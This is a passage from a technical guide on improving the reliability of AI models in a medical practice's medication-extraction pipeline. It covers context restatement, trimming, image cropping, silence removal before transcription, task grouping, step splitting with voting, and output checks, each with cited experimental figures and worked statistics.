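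The restatement should go into a new conversation. When Laban and Hayashi repeated all the information at the end of the old conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the same information in a single message in a new conversation. The practice's harness could collect the clerk's requirements in a form and send them as one request when she has finished. If she prefers to chat, the harness can ask the model to list her requirements and let her correct the list before the harness starts a new conversation. She needs to read the list because the model's guess from an earlier reply could otherwise become an instruction.

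The new request should include only what is still in effect. When Chen and colleagues added a proposed change and its rejection to messages that already contained the complete task, average accuracy fell by 7.5 points, even though the task stayed the same. In the conversations, the rejected proposal appeared in about 60% of the new errors. If the clerk considered weekly totals but chose daily ones, the request should ask for daily totals and not mention weekly ones.

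Restating works badly when the next step depends on something the model wrote. If a user receives a list of references and replies that the second one is wrong, the list needs to stay in the context. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations of this kind with four models, including GPT-5.2. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers at least as good as those with the full history. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked too, but deleting everything clearly made the answers worse. GPT-5 judged the quality of most answers. It agreed with human raters at least 90% of the time, but its judgment is a less objective measure than whether a database query is correct.

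A reasonable starting point for a harness is to summarise old replies but keep the latest exchange, and any reply the user refers to, in full. A summary can drop a dose or preserve an invented one, so the practice would have to test this on its own conversations. The results from Li and colleagues are a reason for extra caution when using it for code. Long agent runs also require a decision about when to clear the context, and the right choice can depend on the model.

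Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, tried four ways of making small models wait for all the details, including a standing instruction, and got marginal or negative gains. Retraining brought the same models to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance on arithmetic, but it changes the model itself and so goes beyond an accommodation.

### Long or irrelevant material

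A long letter can cause failures because of its length or because it contains something misleading. The padding test in the previous section distinguishes these causes, and it's worth running before anyone builds a tool to trim letters.

Work on conversations suggests that misleading content often causes the errors. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for errors that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies, and it flagged 14.3% of the turns. When they retested 96 of the flagged cases with the old replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, the errors disappeared in all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since unrelated text contains no invented fact to carry over. The rejected proposals are stronger evidence. They added only a couple of sentences to a short message, yet GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 95% to 84%.

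Specialists' letters contain many such sentences. "We considered apixaban but have continued warfarin" mentions a drug the patient doesn't take. A filter that keeps every paragraph about medicines will remove the courtesies but keep this sentence. Chen and colleagues tested changes in a user's instructions, so their result may not apply to documents. The practice should still sample letters that mention rejected drugs and give them their own row in the profile.

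A filter can also remove something the model needs. The heading "Stopped on admission" may appear two lines above a list of drugs, and without it the list looks current. The filter should therefore keep headings, neighbouring paragraphs and anything doubtful. The practice can test the filter without running the model, by counting how many doses in the answer key are missing from the trimmed text. Even a filter that keeps 99.5% of doses would damage about 6% of letters with twelve medicines, if the losses were independent (1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 0.06). That is much better than a 20% failure rate, but improving the model cannot reduce it. If the irrelevant material is a second task in the same request, splitting the request is usually better than trimming it.

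### The order and format of the material

Advice to put important material first or last is based on findings that models use the middle of a long input less well. Laban and Hayashi similarly found that their models relied too heavily on the first and last turns of a conversation. With the newer set of models, Li and colleagues found almost no link between a reply's distance from the end and the effect of removing it (a correlation of −0.005). That result comes from chat replies, so it doesn't settle the matter for documents, but it does make a general rule about position hard to defend. Moving the medicines to the top of ten letters is a quick way to check whether position matters there.

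Better evidence supports editing a requirement directly when it changes. Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy was 90.9% when a message already contained the corrected requirement and 85.1% when it gave the old requirement and then proposed and accepted a change. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher with the corrected requirement on arithmetic (92% against 87%) but higher with the appended change on code (97% against 92%). When a clerk amends a request, the harness should normally rewrite the affected line instead of adding a note at the bottom, and its designers should check that this helps on the task at hand.

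Format seems to matter less for strong models. In the comparison of prose with bulleted lists, three of the smaller models lost 8% to 14% of their score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing on average. Tidying the layout of a request is therefore unlikely to help much with a current frontier model.

Converting a document is riskier than tidying a request. The practice's harness turns each letter into plain text, which can separate a dose from its drug in a table of medicines. Writing each row as a full line ("warfarin, 3 mg, evening") keeps them together. But plain text also loses crossings-out, so if a specialist struck through a drug to show that the patient should stop it, the converted letter will list it as current.

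### Image resolution and cropping

When a letter arrives as a scan, the harness may send the model an image instead of text. Many services shrink large images before the model receives them, so small print can become unreadable even when the original scan is sharp.

An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. If the service shrinks the longer side to 1,500 pixels, a decimal point four pixels wide shrinks to less than two, and the model can misread 2.5 mg as 25 mg. If the harness crops the image to the table of medicines and neither side of the crop exceeds 1,500 pixels, the service leaves it at full resolution. Cutting the page into top and bottom halves helps much less, because each half is still 2,480 pixels wide and shrinks to about 60% of that width.

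Cropping an image, like trimming text, can remove information the model needs, such as a column heading or a footnote with an instruction to stop after seven days. It can also cut through a number. Sending the whole page along with the enlarged table gives the model both the layout and the detail, but requires a second image. Overlapping the crops prevents numbers from being split between them, but may produce duplicate entries.

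If cropping helps, the practice should find out why. It can test the whole page, the sharp crop, and the same crop shrunk to the detail it had on the whole page. If only the sharp crop improves the result, that suggests resolution was the problem. If the shrunk crop does just as well as the sharp one, the rest of the page was causing the trouble. Cropping can't recover text that was too faint in the original fax.

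### Removing silence before transcription

Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, sometimes produces fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. This is a problem for clinics that turn recorded consultations into notes.

In the original study, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence or made false associations. Inventions were more common in transcripts of speakers with longer pauses, so the failure particularly affects patients who have difficulty speaking.

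The likely cause is the training data. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) suggests that silence, noise or music was paired with arbitrary text because nobody had checked the data by hand. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript works much like a language model, and when the audio contains little usable information, it produces text that is merely likely. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues played Whisper 301,317 recordings without speech, and it wrote words for 40.3% of them. The most common phrases included "thank you" and "thanks for watching", which they trace to training on video transcripts.

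The problem persists in Whisper's large-v3 version. Zolkepli found that it output words for 26 of 42 silent clips (61.9%) and 97% of 600 music clips. The sample of silent clips is small and compatible with a rate from about 47% to 75%, but even the lower figure is alarming for medical notes.

The accommodation is to remove silence from the recording before Whisper receives it. A small separate program called a voice activity detector marks the stretches that contain speech, and the harness joins them into a new file. Barański and colleagues tested this on short spoken recordings with other sounds added before or after the speech. Their word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so invented words can push it above 100%.

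| Preparation | Recordings with a detected invention | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Silero detector, plus removal of loops and known invented phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The choice of detector makes a large difference. The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the team detected inventions with the same list of phrases and test for repeated text that they used to remove them. "Thank you", the most frequent invention, isn't on the list because people really do say it. Barański and colleagues don't regard any of the methods as complete protection.

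Trimming leaves some errors and adds a few others. The detector may classify a cough or a television as speech and pass it on. It may also cut real speech. If a doctor asks about allergies and the detector drops a quiet "no", the transcript shows the question without an answer, or shows the patient's next remark as the answer. Joining the pieces also removes the pauses and shifts the timings, which matters if the harness uses them to work out who is speaking.

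A clinic therefore has to measure lost speech as well as invented speech, because either measure alone can be misleading. Zolkepli reports that a Malay version of Whisper, retrained partly on sounds without speech, wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered just 41.1% of phrases that people had really spoken, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips that contained repeated speech. Retraining Whisper on clips without speech, along with computer-generated speech containing the commonly invented phrases, did better on both measures, though that again means changing the model.

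Trimming has the advantage of working outside the recogniser. Whisper's original software includes several safeguards against invented text, but Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models in production, doesn't offer them. A clinic that moves to such a program can still trim its recordings. It should also keep the untrimmed recordings so that someone can check a doubtful sentence, and it should test the detector separately on patients with weak or halting speech. The figures in the table come from laboratory mixtures, and recordings from a consulting room may be harder.

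### Testing a change on paired tasks

The way to test any change is to run the same tasks with and without it. Suppose the practice takes 200 letters it didn't use when designing its trimmer. The assistant gets 140 right when given the full letters and 156 right when given the trimmed ones.

| | Right after trimming | Wrong after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in full** | 132 | 8 |
| **Wrong in full** | 24 | 36 |

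Trimming repairs 24 letters and breaks 8, a net gain of 16 letters or 8 percentage points. As in the padding test, only the letters that changed help to decide which version is better. If trimming made no difference, each of these 32 would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,8)] / 2³² ≈ 0.007

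Here C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k letters out of 32. If the practice had tested trimming on a different set of 200 letters and got the same totals, p would have been about 0.07. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because each letter serves as its own comparison. The size of the gain is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13 points.

Somebody then has to read the 8 new failures, because 8 lost doses of insulin would outweigh 24 restored skin creams. The new failures may also have something in common. If 7 of the 8 letters list their medicines in a table, the harness could trim only letters without tables, and the practice would then test that narrower rule on fresh letters.

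Some of the 32 changes may have nothing to do with trimming, because the assistant's answers vary between runs. Running the full letters a second time shows how many results switch on their own. If five go from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, then several of the 24 repairs and several of the 8 broken letters may be due to chance. Running both versions a few more times and comparing each letter's success rate between them gives a clearer answer.

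Even if trimming had broken none of the 140 letters that the assistant originally got right, the true rate of new failures among such letters could be as high as about 2%. A practice that tries ten versions of the trimmer on the same 200 letters and keeps the best one will overestimate how much that version helps, so the winner needs a final test on letters that weren't used to choose it.

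## Splitting the work into smaller requests and steps

A practice that pays for every word it sends may put ten letters into one request so that it sends the instruction only once. The assistant often handles the letters less well this way than it would one at a time, even when they are unrelated. The harness can fix this by sending each letter separately. Dividing one long job into steps is harder, because each step depends on what the previous one passed on.

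### Independent tasks that share a request

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, measured how much less accurately models perform a task when it shares a request with others. (This is a different team from the two led by other researchers named Li.) They gave each model questions one at a time and kept only those it answered correctly three times out of three. Then they put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions, unchanged, into a single request and scored each answer separately. Because a model may get three out of three partly by luck, they took the comparison figures for single questions from fresh runs.

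On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 percentage points lower when ten questions were put in one request. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had the largest drops. Scores fell on six of the eight question sets. The other two need little reasoning, since one asks for single facts and the other for everyday inferences. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so the models weren't running out of room.

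The team scored each question against its own record, so a model that treated each question as it would alone would have shown no loss. The fact that ten questions produce more errors than one therefore doesn't explain this result.

### Less reasoning for each task

The models wrote out much less reasoning per question when questions shared a request. Li and colleagues tagged each question so that they could count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spent on it. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a question receives in a group of k, then approximately

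T(k) / T(1) = kᵐ

The median value of m was −0.54. In a group of ten, each question therefore received about 10^(−0.54) ≈ 29% of the reasoning it received alone, and the ten together received about three times as much as one question alone. The same exponent gives 55% per question in a group of three and 20% in a group of twenty.

Short and long questions lost roughly the same proportion of their reasoning, but accuracy fell unevenly. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on an easy question that needs 200, and 8,000 on a hard one that needs 5,000. In a group of ten, it uses about 290 and 2,300, which is enough for the easy question but not for the hard one. Li and colleagues call tasks like the hard one *fragile*. To test this explanation, they gave models single questions and cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached in a group. Accuracy fell on the same kind of question, and the losses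 were larger, probably because an abrupt stop is worse than a shorter plan. This is good evidence that the shortage of reasoning causes the errors. It is still unknown why models shorten their reasoning when questions are grouped.

The 29% is a poor guide to any particular model. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the seven, the median exponent was −0.15, which means the model still used 71% as much reasoning per question in a group of ten. The team did not count reasoning per question for Claude Opus 5, but its total output per question fell by only 18% in groups of six.

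Fragility was a stable property of a task for a given model. Questions that lost the most accuracy in groups of one size also tended to lose the most in groups of another size, when the order and the other questions in the group were different (a correlation of 0.81, after correcting for noise in the accuracy estimates). Between models the correlation was only 0.24. A practice therefore has to test its own model to find out which of its letters are handled less accurately when grouped with others.

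### Random and measured groups

Grouping saves money, so the practical question is which tasks can share a request safely. Li and colleagues compared random groups of six with groups based on each task's measured losses. For each task they chose the group size k with the highest value of

expected change in accuracy + λ × (1 − relative cost at size k)

where λ sets how much accuracy a saving is worth. Take λ = 0.1 and a group of ten that cuts the cost per letter to 30%. A letter that loses no accuracy in the group scores 0 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, which beats the 0 it scores alone, so it joins the group. A letter that loses 12 points scores −0.12 + 0.07 = −0.05 and goes alone. The team set λ so that the expected average loss stayed within about half a point.

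The table shows changes from sending each question alone. The first row averages eight models, the next two average the seven open-weight models, and the last covers only Claude Opus 5.

| Questions | Random sixes: accuracy | Random sixes: output | Measured groups: accuracy | Measured groups: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | −10.5 points | −61% | +0.2 | −33% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | −5.7 | −42% | −0.2 | −10% |
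| General exam questions (MMLU-Redux) | −7.5 | −68% | −0.2 | −52% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Claude Opus 5 only | −0.9 | −18% | −0.4 | −24% |

Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points here, compared with 7 in the earlier test. The groups were smaller, and this comparison includes questions that Opus 5 sometimes gets wrong when they are asked alone. Its accuracy on those questions can rise or fall when they are asked in a group.

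Measured grouping works well, but it requires running each task many times at several group sizes, which is impractical for a letter that arrives only once. The team also trained a simple program to predict fragility from a task's text. The program did reasonably well across all the open-weight models and question sets, but for Claude Opus 5 it saved almost nothing and lost 2 points. A practice would do better to measure whole classes of letters, then group, say, short typed letters with one or two medicines and send the rest one at a time.

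Grouping several letters into one request may not be worth the trouble. Judging by the figures for Claude Opus 5, sending every question separately produces about 22% more output than sending random groups of six, and the instruction has to be repeated each time. Grouping also risks losing answers. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, models sometimes returned fewer answers than problems. With ten letters in a request, a missing answer could shift the others onto the wrong patients' records. One letter per request is a sensible default for medical notes.

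### Many instructions for one task

A request that covers only one letter can still be overloaded if it has many rules, such as using generic names, leaving out stopped drugs, writing doses in milligrams and listing insulin first. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tested how many rules a model can follow at once, using rules that require no understanding. Each rule replaces one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", throughout a meaningless stream of words. A program can check every replacement, and the rules don't interfere with each other.

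Kutomanov ran 2,958 requests with up to 256 rules on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, and scored 642,430 replacements. From these he estimated that the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the estimate fell to about 18 or 19 rules.

These figures come from a statistical model that separates the number of rules from other kinds of load, so 37 is not a safe limit for a real request. With eight rules and a text made up of only those eight words, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and a longer text of 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right. Accuracy also fell as the model got further into a long answer. Newer models can surely handle more rules, but the effect of density is a reason to consider how often each instruction applies, not just how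 many there are.

Even with a 95% success rate per rule, only about 15% of answers (0.95³⁷) would be completely right if 37 rules each applied once and the errors were independent.

An older result by Harada and colleagues, which Kutomanov reviews, separates this multiplication from the effect of giving the model more instructions at once. GPT-4o followed a single formatting instruction 94% of the time. With ten instructions at once, it followed each one about 85% of the time and all ten in 21% of its answers. If the rate for each instruction had stayed at 94%, it would have followed all ten in 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54% of answers. At 85%, the expected rate is 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%, close to the observed 21%. The extra instructions therefore lowered the success rate for each rule, and the need to follow all ten lowered the overall rate further.

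Splitting can help with the first part of that loss. The practice could ask the model only to extract the medicines and leave the layout to a second request or to ordinary code. Before splitting the request, it could try the easier remedy of repeating the instructions at the end. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, this restored compliance to between 90% and 100% in many cases.

### How errors compound over dependent steps

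When each step uses the result of the last, one mistake can spoil everything after it. Let p₁ be the chance that the first step is right, p₂ the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. The chance that all n steps are right is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and if every step has the same chance p, this becomes pⁿ. At 99% per step, a job of 20 steps succeeds 82% of the time, a job of 100 steps 37% of the time, and a job of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. The number of steps at which success falls to one half is roughly 0.69/(1 − p). That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in each step allows a much longer job.

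The formula pⁿ is easy to misuse because errors can be spread in different ways and still give the same average accuracy. Suppose each letter goes through ten steps, and 90% of all steps come out right. If every step on every letter carries the same risk, about 35% of the letters (0.9¹⁰) will come through without an error. If one letter in ten goes wrong at every step and the other nine never do, 90% of the letters will be free of errors. If nine of the steps always work and the tenth never does, every letter will contain an error.

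A chain will also do better than pⁿ predicts if its later steps repair earlier mistakes, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched again for the graphics cards. An organisation should therefore run the complete chain on real tasks and count the successes, using pⁿ only as a rough warning about the chain's length.

### MAKER: one move per request

Splitting a job into more requests makes it possible to correct each step before the next one starts. Without that correction, splitting doesn't make the job more reliable, because the same number of steps still have to come out right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme demonstration of this approach, a system called MAKER that was built to solve the Towers of Hanoi.

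The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models had to list all the moves in one answer. They usually succeeded with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

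MAKER splits the puzzle into requests for one move each. Each request contains only the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, replies with the next move and the resulting position.

The harness discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asks again. Many harnesses are less strict and try to repair a badly formatted answer. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that overlong or badly formatted replies often came from runs in which the model had become confused. The data support this for length, since about one reply in ten was wrong above roughly 700 tokens, compared with something like one in a thousand among shorter replies.

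Each remaining reply counts as a vote. The harness repeats the request until one answer leads every other by k (here, 3) votes. If the first three votes agree, the move is settled. If one of them differs, the score is 2 to 1, and the leading answer needs two more votes to win 4 to 1. The harness then puts the position from the winning answer into the next request.

### The voting formula

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence of the same length in which the right answer wins. The two sequences differ only in that one has k more wrong votes and the other k more right ones, so the first is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair, which gives the chance that voting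 picks the right answer:

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For s steps, the chance of no error at all is this number to the power s:

P(job) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

At 99% accuracy per vote, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. The table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Wrong moves expected | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
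| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer but adds only about one vote per move. The average number of votes per move is close to k/(2p − 1), or about 3.1 for a lead of three and 4.1 for a lead of four. Going from three to four takes a third more requests and raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. Because errors fall so quickly as the lead grows, the required lead increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

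In the real run, the model got about one move in a thousand wrong. At that error rate, a run that requires a three-vote lead for each move should succeed about 99.9% of the time. MAKER completed every move without an error.

### Where voting fails

The formula assumes that votes on the same move are independent. *Correlated errors* are those that two attempts tend to make on the same cases, so the second attempt adds less protection than its accuracy suggests. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The main benefit of discarding long and malformed replies was that it reduced the number of these double errors.

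If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one at some step, more voting makes things worse. When the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time if voting stops at a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time if it stops at a lead of ten. Even one such step in a million would probably ruin the run. Most of the long letters that failed in the practice's sample profile kept failing on reruns, so voting on them would usually produce a list with a missing dose.

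The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so MAKER only shows that a model can carry out a plan it is given. They knew in advance what counted as a step, and the steps were nearly all alike. The position of the disks contains all the information about earlier moves that the next request needs. Replies were easy to compare because two moves either match or don't, whereas "5 mg twice daily" and "5 mg morning and evening" would count as different votes unless the harness converted them to a common form. The team acknowledges that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle without any model. They chose it as a test bed for long chains and leave open how many important tasks divide this way.

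The paper's cost calculation helps in choosing how large each step should be. When a request covers m moves instead of one, an answer is right only if all m moves are, and many of the answers paid for don't match any other. The expected cost rises by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy on a single move. At 99% accuracy, this factor is 1.09 for ten moves per request, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand. The calculation includes only the cost of the moves, not the cost of sending the strategy again with every request. With that included, ten moves per request could well be cheaper than one.

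### Giving part of the work to ordinary code

If a program can do a step exactly, the harness can run that program and leave only the rest to the model. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested this in a 3D scene editor where users type changes in plain English. The system has to find the objects the user means, choose an operation and extract any values, such as a size or an angle. At first the model did all of this. Gowda then wrote code that finds the objects and the operation from the words of the request, using names people have already given to parts of the scene. The code passes only unclear cases to the model.

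He ran 88 test cases on nine models, from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows the results before and after the change for the smallest model and the one with the highest overall score.

| Sub-task | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the objects | 5% → 91% | 68% → 91% |
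| Choosing the operation | 9% → 86% | 100% → 86% |
| Extracting the values | 68% → 86% | 95% → 91% |
| Handling several operations in one request | 0% → 85% | 85% → 85% |
| Naming an unlabelled part | 67% → 67% | 100% → 100% |
| All cases | 27% → 85% | 89% → 90% |

The smallest model came within five points of the largest. Gowda emphasises that scores for finding objects and choosing operations became almost identical across models. This follows from the design, because code now did both tasks for every model.

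The change made little difference for the strongest model. Code found objects better than Fable 5.1 did, but it chose the wrong operation in three of 22 cases that Fable had got right. The overall gain of one point is about one case, and most of the results for the larger models come from single runs. Moving a step into code avoids the errors a weak model would make on it, but also adds errors that a strong model would not have made, which is a reason to test whether a newer model still needs the split.

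Naming an unlabelled part did not break down into smaller steps, because deciding whether a plain shape is a wheel or a plate takes judgment that no fixed rule can replace. Scores on this task still depended on the model, ranging from 67% to 100%, though on only nine cases. The limitation affects more than this task, because the code can find "the left wheel" only if a person has already named that part. The people who prepare the scenes now have to do the labelling that the model did before, as well as write and maintain the code.

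Specialists' letters are mostly unlabelled. Code can divide a letter into pages, convert micrograms to milligrams, sort a list and spot two entries for the same drug, but it can't reliably decide whether "we would suggest restarting her usual dose" is a current prescription. A rule that looks up drug names in a dictionary will also miss misspelt names, which a language model would probably recognise. The practice should therefore use code for the conversions and the model to read the letters.

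### What splitting costs

When dependent work is split into steps, information can be lost between them. Suppose the first page of a letter ends with "medicines as listed below, except that we have stopped the ramipril", and the list on page five still includes ramipril. A model that receives only page five will copy the drug correctly and put a stopped medicine into the record, an error it could have avoided with the whole letter. No single step has failed, so testing each step separately won't reveal the problem.

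Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having an agent on a long run hand its most demanding steps to a helper that starts with an empty context. The helper would not have to divide its reasoning between those steps and other work, and it would not see any misleading earlier replies, but it would also lack any information the agent failed to pass on.

Handoffs also introduce errors, and more pieces mean more handoffs. For example, a six-page letter might list twelve medicines. If medicines are omitted at the same rate as in short letters, about 6% of such letters will fail however the harness divides them. If each join between pieces also has a 2% chance of separating a drug from its dose, and these errors are independent, the results are as follows.

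| How the harness sends the letter | Joins | Letters with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0 | 20% (from the sample profile) |
| Two parts of three pages | 1 | 8% |
| Three parts of two pages | 2 | 10% |
| Six single pages | 5 | 15% |

In this example, splitting the letter into single pages gives up more than half of the possible improvement, because the assistant can already handle three pages and cutting further only adds joins. Repeating the last few lines of each part at the start of the next would make the joins safer, though the harness would then have to deal with duplicate entries. If the repetition cut the loss at each join to 0.2%, even a letter sent as six single pages would fail only about 7% of the time.

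An error in an early step can also carry through to all the later ones. Suppose the harness first asks for the names of all the medicines in a letter, then sends one request per name to find the dose. A drug missing from the first list never gets a request. If the first step omits one drug in a hundred, about 11% of letters with twelve drugs will produce an incomplete list, even if every later answer is correct. The list will still look complete, because every name on it has a dose.

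The risk is greater when the model writes the plan. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use more computation on each answer, warns that a model may leave out a necessary step or add irrelevant ones. It recommends plans written by people for work with a known process, but notes that a fixed plan can't adapt to an unusual case. People often compromise by writing the outline and having the model fill in the details. Copying doses from letters is routine enough for a fixed plan, perhaps with a rule that sends oddly structured letters to a person.

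The survey describes these problems only in general terms and does not measure them, so an organisation has to measure how much its own handoffs reduce the success rate. One way is to run the later step twice on the same tasks, once with the earlier step's real output and once with a correct version written by a person. If the later step succeeds on 97% of letters with the correct input and 88% with the real one, the earlier step and its handoff account for about 9 points. Improving the later step could then gain at most 3 points, while a check between the steps might recover some of the other 9.

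### Choosing the size of a step

Yang and colleagues list the right size of a step as an open research question, so any rule is provisional. A workable rule is to use the largest piece that the system handles reliably in tests, and to split it further only if the split prevents more errors within the pieces than it adds in combining their results.

Independent tasks have no joins, so the rule is to send them separately unless tests show that a class of tasks does equally well in groups. Dependent work should start as a single request. If the profile shows failures above three pages, the harness should try two parts before it tries six, and it should split the work where little information has to pass between parts, such as between sections rather than in the middle of a table. Anything that applies to the whole letter, like the note about ramipril, has to go into every part. If nobody can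 identify that information for a given kind of letter, those letters should stay in one piece.

Steps as small as MAKER's make sense only for a long chain in which a single error is unacceptable. Even then, each handoff must include everything the next step needs, and the right answer must be the most likely one at every step. The practice's long letters meet neither condition. The practice should start by splitting each letter into two overlapping parts, compare the results with those from whole letters on paired tasks, and count duplicates and stopped drugs as well as missing doses.

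## Adding checks to the output

Trimming a letter or splitting it into parts prevents some errors, but others will still reach the finished list. A check on the output can catch some of these even when nobody knows why the model made them. How much it helps depends on its error rates and on whether it misses the same cases as the model.

### Detection rates and false alarms

A check's *detection rate* is the share of errors that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it flags. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a check has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 95 of the 950 good outputs and 40 of the 50 errors, missing the other ten. A reviewer then has to look at 135 outputs, only 40 of which contain an error. If the reviewer corrects all 40 errors and introduces no new ones, the *residual error rate*,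 the share of finished outputs that are still wrong after every accommodation, falls from 5% to 1%.

The same check is much more efficient where errors are common. Each month, the practice's assistant makes mistakes on 20 of 100 long letters and 9 of 900 short ones. The check would flag 24 long letters, 16 of them correctly, and about 96 short ones, only 7 of them correctly. Running it on every letter gives the pharmacist about 120 to read and leaves about 6 errors in the records, while running it only on the long letters gives her 24 to read and leaves 13 errors. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed dose would do and on whether she would still read carefully when 12 of every 13 flagged short letters are fine.

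Adding a second check with the same detection rate looks very effective on paper. If the two checks miss errors independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them, or 2 of the 50. But suppose one error in ten is invisible to both, perhaps because both read the same badly converted text. Each check still catches 80% overall, so it catches 40 of the 45 visible errors and misses one in nine. If d is the detection rate of each check and u is the share of errors that neither can see, the share that gets past both is

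u + (1 − u) × (1 − d/(1 − u))²

With d = 0.8 and u = 0.1, this comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11%, nearly three times the figure for independent checks. A third check with the same blind spot would only lower it to about 10%, and adding more would never bring it below 10%. False alarms also increase with each added check. If either of two checks can raise a flag, and their false alarms are independent, they will flag 19% of the good outputs, about 180 in this example.

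The practice can measure how much two checks overlap by running both on 100 outputs it knows are wrong. If each check misses 20 and they are independent, about 4 errors should get past both. If 11 do, the checks tend to miss the same errors, and somebody should read those 11 cases to see what they have in common.

A practice without 100 real errors can plant some. In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software, where ordinary programs judge the agents' designs. They ran these programs on correct reference solutions, other valid solutions and deliberately flawed ones. The other valid solutions matter because a check that accepts only the expected answer will raise false alarms on good work. Planted errors need to resemble real ones, because an obvious error, such as a missing dose that stands out on the page, will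 make any check look better than it is.

### Rules, recalculation and source records

Ordinary code provides the most independent check because it doesn't share the model's weaknesses. The practice's count of dose-like expressions is one example. Another rule could compare each dose with the largest amount doctors normally prescribe. It would catch a tenfold overdose from a misread decimal point, however convincing the list looked, but it would miss a 3 mg dose copied as 2 mg. A rule catches only the kinds of error that someone thought of and could define precisely.

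What triggers the rule also matters. The model may skip an instruction to "count the doses before answering." *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) distinguishes written guidance from hooks in Claude Code, a programming agent. Written guidance takes effect only if the model reads and follows it, whereas a *hook* is a command that the harness runs every time a fixed event occurs. A hook that runs before an action can also block it. The practice should therefore have its harness count the doses before a list is saved and block the save if there is a mismatch.

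Recalculation repeats part of the work with a tool that does it exactly. If a letter prescribes six 2.5 mg tablets once a week, code can multiply the numbers the assistant read and compare the result with the weekly total in the assistant's answer. This catches multiplication errors but not misread inputs. If the assistant read "six" as "five", the code would compute 12.5 mg and match the assistant's incorrect total.

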